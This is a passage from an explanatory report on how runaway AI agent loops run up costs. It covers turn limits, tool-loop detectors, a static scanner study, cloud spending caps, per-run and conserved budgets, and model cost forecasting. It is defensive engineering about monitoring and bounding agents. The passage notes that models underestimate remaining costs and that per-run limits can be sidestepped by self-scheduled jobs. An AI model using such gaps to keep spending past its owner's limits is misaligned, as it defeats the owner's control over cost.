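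If a program has no outside input and no randomness, and its entire memory returns to an earlier state, that repetition proves it will go through the same steps forever. Agents don't meet those conditions, because the web page an agent checks may change tomorrow and a model may respond differently to the same prompt. Twenty identical results suggest that an agent is stuck but don't prove it.

### What turn limits count

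The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, ends a run with an error after 10 turns by default, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. OpenAI says developers using the Python edition can replace the error with a prepared reply, such as a request to narrow the question.

LangChain's LangGraph lets developers lay out an agent as a graph of steps, which may lead back to one another. LangChain's *recursion_limit* lists a default limit of 25. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer called nirgi described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished normally under a limit of 50. Another member, who had read the source code, explained that the limit counts rounds of LangGraph's internal scheduler rather than individual model or tool calls. Each model call takes one round, and all the tools that the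 model requests together take one more. The run had therefore used only about 33 to 35 rounds.

By the same member's formula, a simple agent can make 12 model calls under the default limit of 25. That limit doesn't firmly restrict tool calls, since the model could request a hundred at once. In another framework, TanStack, the *maxIterations* limit also counts model turns, not the tool calls within them. A turn limit therefore does little to restrict how many emails an agent can send or how many servers it can rent.

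A graph that reaches its recursion limit is not necessarily faulty. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives two steps that each lead to the other as an example of a cause, but says that complex graphs can reach the default limit naturally, and shows developers how to raise it to 1,000. If the developer has saved the run's state, the agent can resume from where it stopped, with a higher limit. A program that automatically raised the limit and resumed after every such error would have no effective bound.

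These limits restart with each run, which OpenAI describes as one turn in an application's conversation with a user. Some platforms also count across runs. Bubble, a service for building apps without code, has a depth counter called *Infinite recursion protection*, which limits how many times in a row workflows can schedule themselves or one another.

### OpenClaw's repetition detector

AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)*, from a small project for agents that operate a computer, criticizes step budgets for treating ten useful steps the same as ten failed attempts at one step. It adds that a model usually can't detect its own loop, so other software has to. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ended several of their own loops, but an owner can't rely on agents to do this.

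OpenClaw has a detector that examines the tool calls themselves. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, it keeps the last 30 calls and looks for three patterns:

- **Repeated calls.** The agent uses the same tool with the same arguments. OpenClaw warns after ten such calls and blocks them after 20, but only if the results are also identical.
- **Fruitless polling.** The agent keeps checking a background process or command whose status doesn't change.
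- **Alternation.** The agent switches back and forth between two calls without progress.

Separate rules block an agent after ten attempts to use an unavailable tool and stop any pattern that repeats 30 times without progress.

OpenClaw has to ignore irrelevant differences when it decides whether two results match. For a shell command, it compares the status, the exit code (a number that reports success or failure), whether the command timed out, and the output. It ignores the running time, the process number, the session ID and the working directory. But if the output contains the current time, every result presumably looks new, so OpenClaw will warn about the repeated command but never block it.

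The short history may also cause the detector to miss longer patterns. An agent that cycles through three calls makes each of them only ten times in any 30, enough for a warning but not for a block at 20. With a cycle of four, no call appears more than eight times. This assumes that the detector counts matches anywhere in its history, which OpenClaw does not specify. Two alternating calls would appear 15 times each, also too few for a block, which would explain why alternation needs its own rule.

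OpenClaw's detector is off by default. OpenClaw recommends it for smaller models and says the most capable ones rarely need it, but gives no figures. OpenClaw Lab's *Tool-loop detection*, an unofficial copy of an older version of the documentation, also warns that strict settings can block legitimate repeated calls. Calute, a smaller agent project, has its detector on by default, with a critical threshold of only five identical calls in a row and a cap of 25 tool calls per turn.

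OpenClaw leaves one narrower guard on by default. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, OpenClaw compacts it into a shorter version and tries again. An agent that was stuck before compaction may repeat the same calls afterwards, so the guard checks the next three tool calls and ends the run if the tool, arguments and result are the same in all three. The guard stays on if the owner has never set the detector's `enabled` option, but writing `enabled: false` turns off both the detector and the guard, even though `false` is the documented default.

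For a self-scheduling agent, the most important rule is that OpenClaw checks for loops only within the current run, when it can identify that run. Scheduled wake-ups and fresh runs therefore "do not inherit stale loop counts". Without this rule, OpenClaw would block a healthy hourly monitor in less than a day. But the rule means that a loop with one fruitless call per run goes undetected.

### An endless series of acceptable runs

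Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to fetch a supplier's new price list when it comes out. The supplier has decided not to publish one and hasn't told anybody. Each time the agent wakes, it makes four model calls:

1. It requests the supplier's web page and finds the old list.
2. It adds "not published yet" to its notes.
3. It creates a one-time job to check again in an hour.
4. It writes a short report and stops.

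No single run is wasteful, and the agent stops promptly every time. The table compares the agent's runs with the limits of four systems, assuming it runs hourly for a year. None of the systems has all four limits.

| Limit | Allowed in one run | Used in each run | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model turns | 10 | 4 | 35,040 |
| LangChain: scheduler rounds | 25 | 8 | 70,080 |
| OpenClaw: identical calls before a block | 20 | 1 | 8,760 |
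| Calute: tool calls | 25 | 3 | 26,280 |

At a dollar a run, the shop owner pays $8,760 a year for checking for a list that doesn't exist. Lowering the limits would not help much, because any limit that lets the agent finish one check also lets it schedule the next. Even with OpenClaw's detector on, the agent could request the page nine times in every run, or 78,840 times a year, without triggering a warning.

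Keeping the conversation from one run to the next might help an agent notice that it is repeating itself. According to OpenAI, a scheduled automation on its platform can create a new session for each run or continue an existing one. An agent that can read about its last 200 failures may conclude that the list isn't coming, but it may also decide to check once more, so whether the chain stops still depends on the model's choice. The longer history also makes each check more expensive.

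### Searching code for missing limits

Another approach is to examine an agent's code before it runs, as Hou and colleagues did in their July 2026 study of 6,549 agent projects. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a path through the program can keep triggering costly actions, or keep adding to stored data, with no effective bound on the path. Their program, IAL-Scan, looks for loops that nothing in the code would force to stop, without trying to solve the halting problem.

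IAL-Scan works in several stages:

1. It reads a project's Python files and records every loop, model call, tool call, growing store of messages, exit and limit.
2. It builds a graph of these parts, with arrows showing which can lead to which.
3. It finds groups of parts in which each can lead back to all the others. For example, a model call can lead to a tool, whose result leads to another model call. IAL-Scan ignores exits at this stage, because the program may never take them.
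4. It discards loops that do nothing costly and familiar harmless ones, such as those in test code.
5. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, such as a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result or an error.
6. It checks whether a limit covers the whole repeating path.
7. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining cases and can remove some but not add any.

IAL-Scan's graph has to include connections that don't look like loops in the code. In AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, a developer puts several agents in a group chat and the framework passes messages between them. LangGraph follows connections that the developer has declared. IAL-Scan therefore includes a description of how each of eight frameworks behaves. LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 confirmed failures.

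In the sixth stage, IAL-Scan accepts a limit that it can verify, a framework's default, or one that depends on the project's settings. Finding a number called `max_turns` nearby isn't enough, because the check fails if the limit is missing, weak or disabled, doesn't apply to the repeating path, or can be bypassed by that path.

IAL-Scan classifies loops that read results page by page as harmless. Ignoring them avoids false alarms like the one Lambda raised over the AWS customer's two functions, but IAL-Scan would also miss such a loop if it never ended.

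### What the study found

IAL-Scan raised 74 alerts. Two of the researchers reviewed each one separately, agreed on 94.6% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, and sorted them by the path that repeats:

| Repeating path | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with no limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls with no limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chats between agents with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
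| Workflow loops with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 | 4 |

One of the retry loops is in a project called LiteRAG. Its planner prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply as structured data. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. If the model made the same formatting mistake every time, the planner would run indefinitely.

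NVIDIA's virtual-assistant blueprint, a published design for developers to adapt, has a similar fault. The assistant calls a model in a loop that ends only when the model returns a tool request or usable text. Otherwise, the assistant adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. This reminder is sensible, and one or two attempts will probably be enough in most cases, but the code doesn't limit the number of attempts if the model keeps returning empty replies.

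The NVIDIA code also shows how a framework's limit can miss a loop. The code is written as a single LangGraph step. If a developer runs it that way, LangGraph starts the step once and waits for it to finish, so the round counter doesn't advance while the assistant keeps calling the model. Such loops may explain some of the 23 failures that the researchers found in LangGraph projects despite the default limit of 25 rounds, but they don't report how many.

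A counter that covered every attempt would fix this loop in a line or two of code. The six false alarms show that developers often put such limits in less obvious places. In each case, the researchers found an effective bound that IAL-Scan had missed, such as a counter outside the loop, a cap of two tool calls or a combination of retry limits and timeouts.

### How much the scan misses

Of IAL-Scan's 74 alerts, 68 were confirmed failures, a precision of 91.9%. The share of all failures that it found is unknown.

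To look for failures that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex all 264 projects in which IAL-Scan's early stages had found something suspicious. Separately, they had a model read the projects' Python files one at a time. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures, and the file-by-file method found 23. The researchers then reviewed 239 other places that either method had flagged and confirmed seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed.

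IAL-Scan therefore found at most 68 of the 75 known failures, and its share of all failures could be much lower because nobody searched the remaining 6,285 projects with another method. For the same reason, the 47 affected projects, 0.7% of the total, are only a minimum for how common the fault is.

The comparison with Codex also favours IAL-Scan, which gets a perfect score by definition because the 68 failures are the ones it found. Codex had three minutes for each project and ran out of time or hit an error limit in 75 of them. It raised 140 alerts and used about 34 times as many tokens per project as IAL-Scan. The difference in token use will probably hold up better than the difference in detection, because a better model with more time might well find more than 50 failures.

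The precision also depends on a model. Without the GPT-5.5 review, IAL-Scan would have reported 340 possible loops, of which 272 were false. In repeated scans, the earlier stages produced the same 340 each time, but the review kept 68, 64 and then 60 of the real failures. With GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer, it kept only 41. When the review wrongly rejects a real failure, the developer misses a warning. That is less serious than a model failing to stop a loop that is already costing money, but it makes a single clean scan weak evidence that a project is safe.

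The study also excludes loops that look normal in the code but make no meaningful progress. The agent waiting for the price list is in such a loop. Its requests succeed, its conversation ends and its code may contain no unbounded loop. It makes no progress because the supplier will never publish the list, and the agent's code doesn't show that.

### Loops that close outside the code

IAL-Scan can already connect parts of a program that never call each other directly, if it has a description of the framework between them. A scheduler could be described the same way, with one arrow in the graph from creating a job to the scheduler and another from the scheduler to the start of the agent's next run. A self-scheduling agent would then appear as a loop, and IAL-Scan could check whether any limit covered it.

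The current version doesn't do this. Hou and colleagues say it handles project-specific schedulers poorly, along with stopping rules that depend on outside conditions. If IAL-Scan can't determine what a piece of code will start, it records the target as unknown instead of drawing a definite arrow. This would often happen with a job that a model writes at run time. The agent could also create a job through the shell, and the code would then show only that the agent can run commands.

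Even with a complete description, the scan would find a loop in every self-scheduling agent, because any agent with a tool for creating jobs could create one that starts the agent again. It couldn't identify which agents would actually keep going, but it could show whether the platform had an effective limit on the whole chain. A seven-day expiry that a run could renew wouldn't qualify, and neither would a turn limit on each run. A budget shared by the whole chain would qualify if the agent couldn't increase it or start work outside it.

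This check would be useful when a company chooses or configures an agent platform, but detecting that a particular agent has been looking for the same price list since March requires monitoring its runs.

### Comparing one run with the next

Detecting a lack of progress across runs requires a record that outlasts each run. The platform could save a short summary of what the agent did and found, compare it with the summaries of earlier runs, and count how many consecutive runs made no progress. It would also need to identify which runs belong together, using either a lineage record or a label the owner assigned to the project.

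The harder choice is what to compare. Each possibility has its own errors:

| Comparison | Fruitless run that it misses | Useful run that it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments | The same search in different words | A nightly backup |
| Results of the calls | An unchanged page that displays the time | A monitor that finds no change |
| Changes to files | A run that only updates its own notes | A monitor that finds no change |
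| Distance from a goal, such as the number of failing tests | A run that deletes the failing tests | Preparation before any test can pass |

The price-list agent would pass the test on files because it writes "not published yet" in its notes every hour. To catch it, the platform would have to ignore the notes and compare only the supplier's page. On another project, the notes might be the only output, so ignoring them would hide real progress.

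Comparing each run only with the one before it would miss a cycle. One run might rewrite a file in one style and the next change it back, so the agents would keep changing the project without making progress. To detect this, the platform could save a hash of the files after each run and compare it with all earlier hashes. A match would not prove that the runs are stuck in a loop, since an agent may have a good reason to undo a change.

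Measuring distance from a goal seems the most promising option where the goal is numerical, but a single overall score can hide a serious loss in one area. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) had an agent improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. Two of the agent's candidates had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference too small to be meaningful. In the northern forests, however, the higher-scoring candidate reduced accuracy by 0.086 and the other by only 0.004. A progress test based on the overall score would have rated the two as equal or ranked the one that lost more accuracy there higher.

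Srinivasan and Paragiri's answer was a separate program that watched the agent and had another model judge the regional results. In the clearest run, it rejected the higher-scoring candidate. The program could also overrule the agent's decision to stop. It did so twice, and one of those runs ended with the original model still the best. More searching may have been worthwhile in that run, but a monitor that can restart an agent could keep doing so forever if the goal is impossible and the monitor has no limit of its own.

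### When "no change" is the right answer

A monitor causes the most difficult false alarms, because on most days its correct result is that nothing has happened. Suppose an agent checks a website every hour for a fault that occurs about once a month, or once in 720 runs. If faults are equally likely at any hour, the chance of *n* quiet runs in a row is

(1 − 1/720)^n

A healthy monitor has about a 97% chance of finding nothing in 24 runs, so a rule that stopped the agent after a day without findings would nearly always stop a healthy monitor. To reduce that chance to 5%, the owner would have to allow about 2,156 runs without findings, or 90 days. At a dollar a run, a useless job with the same threshold would cost more than $2,000 before the alarm. A monitor for rarer events would need a longer wait.

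Comparing results more carefully can't always distinguish a useful monitor from a useless one, since both may return exactly the same thing. The difference depends on what the owner expects. When creating a job to watch for a price list, the owner could give the date they expect it by, and the platform would ask for instructions if that date passed. For a monitor with no expected end, the owner could set a date to review whether it is still needed. The owner could also test the monitor by making a harmless change that it should report, although this would show only that the monitor works, not that anybody still wants it.

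A platform can also reduce the harm from its mistakes by slowing a job down instead of stopping it. If each unchanged result doubled the delay, from one hour up to a maximum of a day, the price-list agent would run about 370 times in a year instead of 8,760. It would still find a late list within a day of its release. A monitor that has to report a fault within the hour would need to keep its fixed interval, and its owner would have to pay for the runs that find nothing.

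## Spending caps, and why alerts arrive too late

A spending cap adds up the cost of the work and stops it at a set amount. It can do this without anyone determining whether a monitor is still useful or whether two jobs are really the same. But providers often finish adding up the cost some time after the work is done, so the cap may take effect too late.

### Alerts, caps and reservations

A budget alert, such as the one on Milkie Way's $7 budget, sends a message but lets the work continue. A hard cap blocks further work once recorded spending reaches the limit, but the owner may still have to pay for work the provider had not yet recorded.

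Before each call, a platform that uses reservations sets aside the most that the call could cost. If the remaining budget can't cover that amount, the platform refuses the call. When a call ends, the platform replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost.

Suppose an agent has spent $9.70 of a $10 budget. Its next call would send 50,000 tokens and allow a reply of up to 8,000. At the Claude Opus 4.5 prices used earlier, the input would cost $0.25 and the longest possible reply $0.20, for a total of $0.45, but only $0.30 remains. The platform can refuse the call or limit the reply to 2,000 tokens, which lowers the maximum cost to $0.30. A cap based only on past spending would allow the full call, because $9.70 is less than $10.

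The platform must record the reservation before the call starts. Otherwise, ten subagents that checked the balance at the same moment would each find $0.30 available, and together they could spend $3.

AWS already makes such a check for Braket, its service for renting time on quantum computers. According to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025), Braket rejects a task before creating it if the task would exceed the remaining budget. AWS can presumably calculate the price of a quantum task from the request. A model call is harder to price in advance because the price depends on the length of the reply, so the platform has to assume the longest reply allowed.

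### How far spending runs past the limit

If a control works from old data, the amount spent beyond the limit is roughly

overshoot = spending rate × delay

A hard cap is delayed mainly by the lag in the billing data, and an alert is further delayed by the time a person takes to notice it and stop the work.

In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, the developer zanbezi describes a 2026 case of key misuse, rather than a runaway loop, in which the delay was very expensive. Zanbezi's project on Google's Firebase platform had handled only user logins for over a year. Its key was in code that ran in visitors' browsers, where anyone could copy it, and nothing limited the key to the login service. Shortly after zanbezi added a small AI feature, automated requests to Gemini, Google's AI model, began to arrive overnight on that key.

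zanbezi had set a budget alert at €80 and another for unusual costs, but both arrived a few hours late. When zanbezi reacted, the cost was already about €28,000. The requests stopped once zanbezi had disabled the service and replaced the keys, but delayed charges raised the total to more than €54,000. Google refused to reduce the bill, although one of its employees later offered in the same thread to look into the case.

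The bill averages about €4,150 an hour over 13 hours. At that rate, spending would have passed €80 in just over a minute, and the €26,000 that had not yet appeared when zanbezi reacted equals more than six hours of spending. Changing the threshold would have made little difference, since even an €800 alert would have been due within twelve minutes.

The table applies the formula to this case, to the DN42 agent and to the invented agent that costs a dollar an hour. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, reports that AWS updates the data behind its budget tool up to three times a day, so the updates are about eight hours apart at best. InfoQ puts the longest lag in AWS's billing data at 24 hours.

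| Case | Spending per hour | Overshoot after 10 minutes | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hourly agent | $1 | $0.17 | $8 | $24 |
| DN42 agent | $272 | $45 | $2,176 | $6,528 |
| Firebase key | €4,150 | €690 | €33,200 | €99,600 |

A day's delay hardly matters for the slow agent, but it would have made a cap of any ordinary size almost irrelevant for the Firebase key.

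An owner can shorten the delay by monitoring actions instead of bills. As InfoQ points out, AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, shows a new server or a model call within minutes, although the cost may not appear until the next day. An alarm on that log could have alerted the DN42 agent's operator to the first oversized servers while the agent was still building more.

### Which limits stop work at the end of 2026

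AWS's older tool, AWS Budgets, can take action as well as send alerts, but it acts on the delayed billing data. In September 2026, AWS announced a monthly spend limit that pauses a whole project, as the software developer Willison notes in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026). The lowest limit is $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. So far, only a limited number of customers have access to the feature, which may be why Convective still wrote on December 4 that AWS has no hard limit.

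Owners can also choose gentler measures that begin earlier. AWS can pause a project's most expensive resources about four days before it expects the project to reach its limit. It pauses a Lambda function by disconnecting its triggers, which would end a loop like the thumbnail function's without deleting any code. AWS mentions a runaway Lambda function as a reason to use this option. But a fast runaway could take a project from normal spending to its limit within an hour, so a forecast that looks days ahead may come too late.

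AWS doesn't say how soon it pauses a project that reaches the new limit, but it describes the limit as the most a customer will pay in a month. When an owner restarts a paused project, AWS takes account of "any usage that was not charged". This suggests that AWS doesn't charge for usage over the limit, at least until the owner restarts the project.

More controls are coming. Faisal reports in *AWS re:Invent* (2026) that on December 1 AWS announced spending caps for Bedrock, its service for AI models. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* also lists budgets for AI spending and a cost estimate for each agent.

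Google made its spend caps generally available in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). Each cap applies to one service in one project. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. The list does not include Firestore, the database that accounted for nearly all of Milkie Way's bill.

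Google uses estimated costs so that it can act before the final figures arrive. Once the estimate exceeds the cap, Google refuses new requests but lets those in progress finish. The customer pays for any usage above the cap.

Google lifts the cap automatically when the next month begins, so a runaway loop with messages still waiting in a queue could start again on the first. If the owner lifts the cap sooner to restore the service, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the owner also raises the amount.

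The Gemini API also has a monthly spending cap on each billing account, ranging from $250 in the lowest paid tier to $100,000 or more in the highest, and owners can add caps for individual projects (Google, *Billing*). The spending data can be about ten minutes old, and users are responsible for what they spend in that time, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. With the $250 cap and a ten-minute delay, the Firebase bill would probably have been around €1,000.

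New Gemini customers normally pay in advance. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every project on the account stops working. Late data can push the balance below zero, and Google then deducts the difference from the next purchase. An owner can turn on automatic top-ups, but prepayment then no longer limits spending unless the owner also sets a monthly maximum for the top-ups.

At OpenAI, the owner has to turn enforcement on. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which leave traffic running, from hard limits, which make requests fail. A hard limit can cover an organization or a project, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists one for a single API key. OpenAI says spending can slightly exceed the limit before enforcement takes effect.

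Some customers have reported much larger overshoots. In the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one customer said a project had spent $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap. Another replied that hard limits had not worked for about a year, which the first customer disputed. The complaint may concern an earlier version of the controls.

OpenAI rejects requests over the spending limit with error 429, which it also uses when a program sends requests too quickly. A program that checks only this number may keep waiting and retrying until the month ends. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* tells developers to check the more specific error code, because retrying won't restore access.

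Anthropic lets administrators set daily, weekly or monthly spending limits for an organization, a workspace or a single user, though at least some of these controls require an Enterprise plan. A company can also route requests through its own Claude gateway, a program that checks them before passing them on. In Anthropic's example, the gateway allows every developer $500 a month and contractors no more than $100 a day.

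| Provider | What stops work | Where it applies | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Monthly limit, in limited release | Project | Unclear |
| Google Cloud | Monthly cap on four services | One service in one project | Not instant |
| Gemini API | Monthly caps | Billing account or project | About 10 minutes |
| Gemini API, prepaid | Empty balance | Billing account | Usually minutes |
| OpenAI | Monthly hard limit, if turned on | Organization, project or key | Not instant |
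| Anthropic | Daily, weekly or monthly limit | Organization, workspace or user | Unclear |

### One cap for every run

How much a runaway can cost under a monthly cap depends on when in the month it starts. Suppose a company usually spends $8,000 a month on models and sets a cap of $10,000. A runaway that starts on the first could use nearly all of the $10,000, while one that starts on the last day would reach the cap after about $2,000.

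When spending reaches the cap, the provider stops all the company's calls, because it counts them together. If this happens on the second of the month, the program that answers customers stops along with the faulty agent. Raising the cap can let the faulty agent start spending again too, so someone first has to find the run that caused the spending, and a monthly total doesn't show that.

A slow runaway loop may never reach the cap. The hypothetical hourly agent costs $720 in 30 days, which is within the company's spare $2,000, so it could continue for years.

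Smaller limits reduce both problems. With Anthropic's example limit of $100 a day, a contractor's faulty agent could waste about $100 before it stopped, and everyone else could keep working. Giving each agent its own OpenAI key with its own limit would have a similar effect. But a job may use several keys or share one with other jobs, so neither limit necessarily covers a single run.

### TokenOps, a budget for each run

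Microsoft built TokenOps, a freely available control system, to give each run its own budget. A budget cap with a ten-minute delay would have stopped the Firebase misuse fairly early, so Microsoft goes too far when it argues that ordinary caps cannot stop a runaway because the total is known only afterwards. Its stronger argument is that gateways usually count spending by key or team, whereas an agent's run can spread over several keys, providers and machines.

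A run under TokenOps goes as follows:

1. The task receives a run ID, and every agent that works on it uses the same ID.
2. Before each model call, a small program around the model client checks how much the run has spent. It can allow the call, shorten it, send it to a cheaper model or refuse it.
3. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps tries once to make the run cheaper. It can switch models, trim the prompt and tell the agent to answer from what it already has.
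4. If the most expensive possible version of the next call wouldn't fit in the budget, TokenOps limits the length of the reply or halts the run.
5. After each call, it records the actual cost in a ledger that all the agents share.
6. Once the run has used its budget, TokenOps refuses all its later calls until an operator resumes it.

Other rules cap the number of steps and the number of simultaneous calls, or stop a run that keeps repeating an action with the same result. No model takes part in these decisions, so an agent can't get past a limit by giving reasons for an exception.

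Microsoft added the ledger to fix an early fault. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a $2 budget for one run, but they worked in separate processes that each kept their own count of spending. Both counts started at zero, so the agents could spend $4 in total without failing a check.

Even with the fix, a smaller gap remains, because TokenOps saves time by normally checking a local copy of the total and updating the shared ledger just after each call. Two agents on different machines could therefore both pass a check before either cost appeared in the ledger. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a short delay.

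Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials with two existing agent systems, browser-use and MetaGPT. The average cost per run fell 78.9%, from $0.068 to $0.014. The number of runs that finished successfully within the cap rose from 18 to 26.

These results are promising, but the trials were small, and the 27 ungoverned runs cost only $1.84 in total. Microsoft says that TokenOps cannot judge whether an answer is correct. An agent that has to answer from what it already has will finish sooner, but some of its answers may be worse.

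### When the job continues in a new run

Microsoft defines a run as one task from its first model call to its last, including any subagents. This definition works for a task that finishes in one go, but it is less clear how it applies when an agent schedules a job for tomorrow and stops.

Suppose the owner of the price-list agent sets a cap of $2 per run, twice the cost of an hourly check. If every scheduled job starts with a new run ID, it also starts with a new $2. No run ever reaches its cap, and the agent still spends $8,760 in a year. The caps would have allowed

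8,760 runs × $2 = $17,520

and that figure rises with every further run. A fresh allowance for each follow-up job therefore puts no limit on the chain. It is the same mistake as the two agents with separate counts, except that the runs follow one another.

TokenOps would not keep such an agent stopped either. It blocks a run by its ID, so a job the agent had already scheduled under another ID could still start.

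The platform could instead store the original run ID with each follow-up job and charge all of them to one budget. The $2 would then pay for two checks, and the owner would have to decide whether to pay for more. The shared budget limits total spending as long as every job keeps the ID and the agent can't add money.

A shared budget does, however, let one job use money that the others need. If an agent starts ten subagents that share $10 and the first gets stuck, that one may spend it all before the other nine have done anything useful. To prevent this, the platform can make the agent divide the money among the subagents in advance.

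### Budgets that a run must divide

Under a conserved budget, a run pays for each new job out of its own allowance. Unlike telephony's Max-Breadth, this limits the total, because no other job can use money that one job has spent.

Ethereum, a blockchain whose computers run small programs called contracts, has used such a budget since 2015. Each operation has a price in units called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and must be able to pay for all of it before anything runs. When one contract calls another, it passes on part of its gas and gets back whatever the second contract doesn't use. A contract that loops forever runs out of gas. The network then undoes what the failed call did, but the sender still pays for the gas.

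Since October 2016, a rule known as EIP-150 has limited each call to 63/64 of the caller's remaining gas. The caller keeps at least 1/64, which may be enough to deal with a call that fails. If no contract in a chain used any gas itself, the share left after *d* calls would be

(63/64)^d

About half the gas would remain after 44 calls, and roughly a ten-millionth after 1,024, which is Ethereum's limit on call depth. Before the rule, attackers could call a contract from so deep in a chain that its next call would hit this limit and fail. Now the gas runs out before a chain gets that deep.

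A contract also can't start a new transaction to get more gas. Someone outside has to send the transaction and pay for it. An agent scheduler that gives each follow-up job a fresh allowance doesn't have this barrier.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. L3M is an agent harness from Amazon, written in Lean, a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. Its budget is called fuel, and each unit allows one model call. An agent that creates another lends it part of its own fuel. L3M blocks any loan larger than what the parent has left, and an agent cannot edit the record that holds its budget.

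L3M's theorem about this covers the moment when a parent lends to one or more children:

sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's limit

If a parent with 100 units of fuel lends 40 to one child and 30 to another, it can have at most 30 left. The same limit applies when the children lend to their own children, so a single round of lending can't create fuel at any level of the tree.

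Eisenach and colleagues state that the proof covers only one batch of loans. To extend it to a whole run, they would also have to cover later loans and returned fuel. This gap is important for a chain of follow-up jobs because the loan returns to the parent when L3M retires a child. If the returned amount included calls the child had already made, a parent could lend the same 40 units to one child after another without end. L3M may well deduct those calls, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

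Fuel also doesn't measure money. A call uses one unit whether it reads 2,000 tokens or 200,000, although at $5 per million tokens the input costs a cent in the first case and a dollar in the second. To turn fuel into a spending limit, the owner would also have to cap the size of each call. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a session with no fuel limit is bounded only by the provider's bill. Their experiments tested permissions and review, so they don't show how well agents work when fuel is short.

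A self-scheduling agent can ask L3M to wake it when some condition holds, such as the arrival of a message. Each request can wake the agent only a limited number of times, and the model can have at most 16 requests at once. L3M wakes the same agent with the same budget record, so waking presumably doesn't add to its budget.

### Ten dollars in a tree of jobs

Suppose an owner gives job A $10 to research three suppliers, and A creates jobs B, C and D to do the work. The platform takes the money for each new job from the job that creates it.

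| Event | Spent so far | A has | B has | C has | D has | B's new job has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner funds A | $0 | $10 | | | | |
| A spends $1 on a plan | $1 | $9 | | | | |
| A creates B, C and D | $1 | $1 | $4 | $3 | $1 | |
| B spends $1.50 | $2.50 | $1 | $2.50 | $3 | $1 | |
| B asks for two jobs at $1.50 each | $2.50 | $1 | $1 | $3 | $1 | $1.50 |
| C spends $1.20 and finishes | $3.70 | $2.80 | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1.50 |

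Every row adds up to $10. B requested two new jobs, but it had only $1 left after paying for the first, so the platform refused the second. C returned its unused $1.80 to A, which can spend it on another job. If each of these five jobs had received its own $10, they could have spent $50 in total, and every further job would have raised that limit by $10.

The shape of the tree no longer affects the total. If every run costs at least a dollar, $10 pays for at most ten runs, whether they form a chain or all start at once. In general,

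number of runs ≤ budget ÷ lowest cost of a run

A platform's minimum charge for creating a job must be above zero. Otherwise, an agent could pass an empty task along forever without spending any of its budget. Ethereum avoids this by charging for every operation, and an agent platform could charge a small fee for every job.

A conserved budget limits the loss, but it stops worthwhile work as well as waste. A useful monitor that costs $1 an hour to run would stop after ten hours on a $10 budget, unless its owner added more.

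### Whether agents can foresee their costs

To divide its money well, A must estimate how much B, C and D will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make such estimates. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, worked on four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, questions that needed web searches, software repairs and running a simulated warehouse.

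The researchers recorded each model working without a spending limit. They then showed the model its own record up to each step and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible.

On every kind of task, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. The ranges were often wrong too. The best result was Gemini's on the warehouse task, where its ranges contained the true figure 50.2% of the time. On the software repairs, the rate varied by model from 6.5% to 44.3%. Models that were better at a task were not much better at predicting its cost.

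Models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

The warnings still had some value. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving would have been largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also gave the most false warnings, on 6.6% of the steps it judged in runs that went on to succeed.

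A parent agent running on one of the tested models would probably give its child agents too little budget for some of them to finish, though newer models may estimate better. A model's own forecast could still be useful as an early warning, backed by a firm budget in case the warning comes too late.

### A second way of paying

Even a firm limit can fail if it covers only one of the ways an agent can pay. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes such a case. In July 2026, the developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of OpenAI's Codex and told each to keep working until its part was complete. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which includes a limited amount of use.

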